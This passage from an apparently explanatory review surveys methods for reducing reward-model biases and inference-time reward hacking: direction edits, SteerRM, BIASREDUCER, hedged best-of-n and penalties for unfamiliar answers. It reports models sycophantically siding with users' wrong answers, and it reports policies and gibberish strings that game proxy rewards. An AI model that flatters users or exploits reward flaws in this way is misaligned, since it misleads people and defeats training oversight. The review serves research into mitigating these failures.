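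All five models shared other biases. Each scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when "I'm not entirely sure" came first. Adding that phrase to correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The group also tested sycophancy by having the user suggest wrong answers to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. The models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time.

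To remove a bias, the group uses the fact that these reward models compute their score from a final hidden state $h$ as $r = w \cdot h + b$. They take the average hidden state for answers with the feature, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to a direction $p$ of length one. They then delete that direction from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p, \qquad r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

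The second equation follows from the first. The edit lowers the score by the product of $p \cdot h$, which measures how strongly the feature is present in the answer, and $w \cdot p$, which measures how much the score depends on that feature. If these are 4 and 0.5, the score falls by 2 points.

On arithmetic problems with 64 candidate answers each, the edit for length reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007. But the share of selected answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The edit keeps answers from scoring high because of their length, but it doesn't make the reward model any better at arithmetic. All the edits combined lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

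The same edit can help one model and damage another. The group measured the correlation between the confidence label a reward model favoured, such as "confidence: high", and whether the model could answer the question. Deleting the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one, whose use of confidence had been partly justified.

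The edit didn't work for sycophancy, because the group couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Averaging the five models in an ensemble might partly cancel their length biases, which point in different directions, but it wouldn't fix the sycophancy or the preference for confident wording, which all five share.

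Newer methods edit more selectively. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find ten internal features that respond to Markdown formatting, then switched them off. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is often the better formatted one.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, prepared a separate edit for each of several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. For every new dataset, their program chooses which edits to apply by looking at the scores, without knowing which answers people preferred. Here is the average accuracy of five reward models on three tests of bias:

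| Test | Original | Retrained with the RRM method | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Human choices that conflict with style | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the 18-point gain in the middle row is less impressive than it looks. On average, the edited models no longer followed style, but they didn't follow the human preference either. Individual models scored between 40% and 70%.

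Liu, Miao and colleagues also used GRPO to train two small policies against both the original reward model and an edited one. The Qwen policy's average answer length rose from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. A judge model rated its answers 4.29 out of 10 after training with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. The Llama policy's ratings were almost identical, at 4.02 and 4.01, but its sycophancy was much lower with the edited reward model.

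### Choosing when to stop the search

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and search less. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. As before, let $u$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score below a given answer, so that best-of-$n$ returns an answer at position $u$ with density $n u^{n-1}$. If $q(u)$ is the average gold reward at that position, the expected gold reward and its slope are

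$$f(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du, \qquad f'(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\, u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $1 + n \log u$ is positive when $u$ is above $e^{-1/n}$, roughly the top $1/n$ of answers, and negative below that. At $n = 16$, it is positive for the top 6%. More samples therefore help as long as the top 6% really are better than the answers below them, with the answers near the top counting most. The group's program, HedgeTune, looks for the $n$ where the slope reaches zero.

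The paper states a theorem that the expected gold reward has at most one turning point for any measure of quality. The theorem needs a further assumption, that quality itself changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. Suppose instead that quality is 0 for the lower half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the top 0.01%, and 1 within the top 0.01%. Expected quality then rises to 0.93 at $n = 6$, falls to about 0.06 at $n = 500$ and recovers to 0.99 at $n = 50{,}000$. Measured curves have mostly turned at most once, but if one turns more often, a program that searches for a zero slope could stop at the wrong place.

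Developers can also select less strictly instead of changing $n$. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its proxy reward. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and $\lambda = 0$ gives a random choice. In a constructed test, the proxy ranked the top 5% of answers in reverse order and everything else correctly. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n.

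The group also tested proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on gold-model labels with random errors added. Wherever the gold reward rose and then fell, a well-chosen $n$ or $\lambda$ kept it near its peak. Finding the right value requires gold rewards for a sample of answers, and probably a new sample whenever the policy or the reward model changes. Hedging also doesn't fix the reward model's flaws, so it offers no protection if someone uses the same model in a stronger search.

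### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A single stopping point restrains the search equally for every answer, although the reward model may be reliable on some and not on others. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of each answer according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's hidden state on typical answers. On an unusual answer, the predictor tends to make a larger error, and the adjusted score is

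$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the reward model's hidden state and $P$ is the predictor's guess. The predictor shouldn't be too good. A larger one copied the hidden states more accurately but selected worse answers, perhaps because it could also reproduce the states of unfamiliar text.

The group trained the predictor on answers to school arithmetic problems, then ran best-of-n with up to 512 samples from a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on three sets of questions. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any $n$ and the accuracy at 512:

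| Selection by | School arithmetic | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On familiar problems, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak, which hedging can't do. Surprisingly, on the two harder sets (last row), ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, because the reward model was so poor there that any use of it made the results worse.

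Part of the penalty's success may come from formatting. The prompt told the policy to end with the final number in a set form. In the paper's main example, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that didn't use this form. With the penalty, the highest-scoring answer was short, correct and in the right form. Choosing typical answers works well when most answers are in the right form and many are correct. But the same penalty could reject the best answer to an open-ended question, because that answer might be unusual. These experiments can't measure how large that problem would be, since all three sets have answers that a program can check.

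### Searching the repaired models again

The studies differ greatly in how hard they searched after the repair:

| Repair | Search against the repaired version | Designed to find its flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | The attack again after each round, and reinforcement learning | Yes, with the method used for the repair |
| Ensembles | Best-of-64 and reinforcement learning | No |
| RRM | Best-of-64, DPO and reinforcement learning | No |
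| Edits by Fein and colleagues | Best-of-64 | No |
| BIASREDUCER | Best-of-256 and reinforcement learning | No |
| Hedging | Best-of-n and its variants | No |
| Penalty for unfamiliar answers | Best-of-512 | No |

Reinforcement learning adapts to a repaired reward model, which makes it a harder test than best-of-n, but it can still miss many flaws. In synthetic experiments with Adv-RM, an attack policy found about ten times as many bad answers as plain overtraining did.

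None of these studies reports a test against the kind of gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found, and nearly all of them predate that search. Adv-RM came closest with long answers that contain nonsense, but its attack policy has no token mapping.

The test would be easy to run with the published method, which also works on text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues' algorithm converts the mapped tokens into text and retokenizes it before scoring, so the high scores survive the conversion. Fein and colleagues have already edited the two reward models that the search fooled. But an edit for length or confidence seems unlikely to close a gap of up to 26 points. The penalty for unfamiliar answers is more promising, since the predictor was never trained on gibberish and should reproduce its hidden states badly. However, training a policy on the adjusted score would favor strings that combine a high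 reward with a small prediction error, and such strings may exist.

The simplest repair would be to retrain the reward model on the gibberish, which wouldn't require a second reward model. But this might not generalise. A new permutation of the vocabulary would start the search from different gibberish, and a reward model that had learned to reject the first set of strings might still give high scores to the next.
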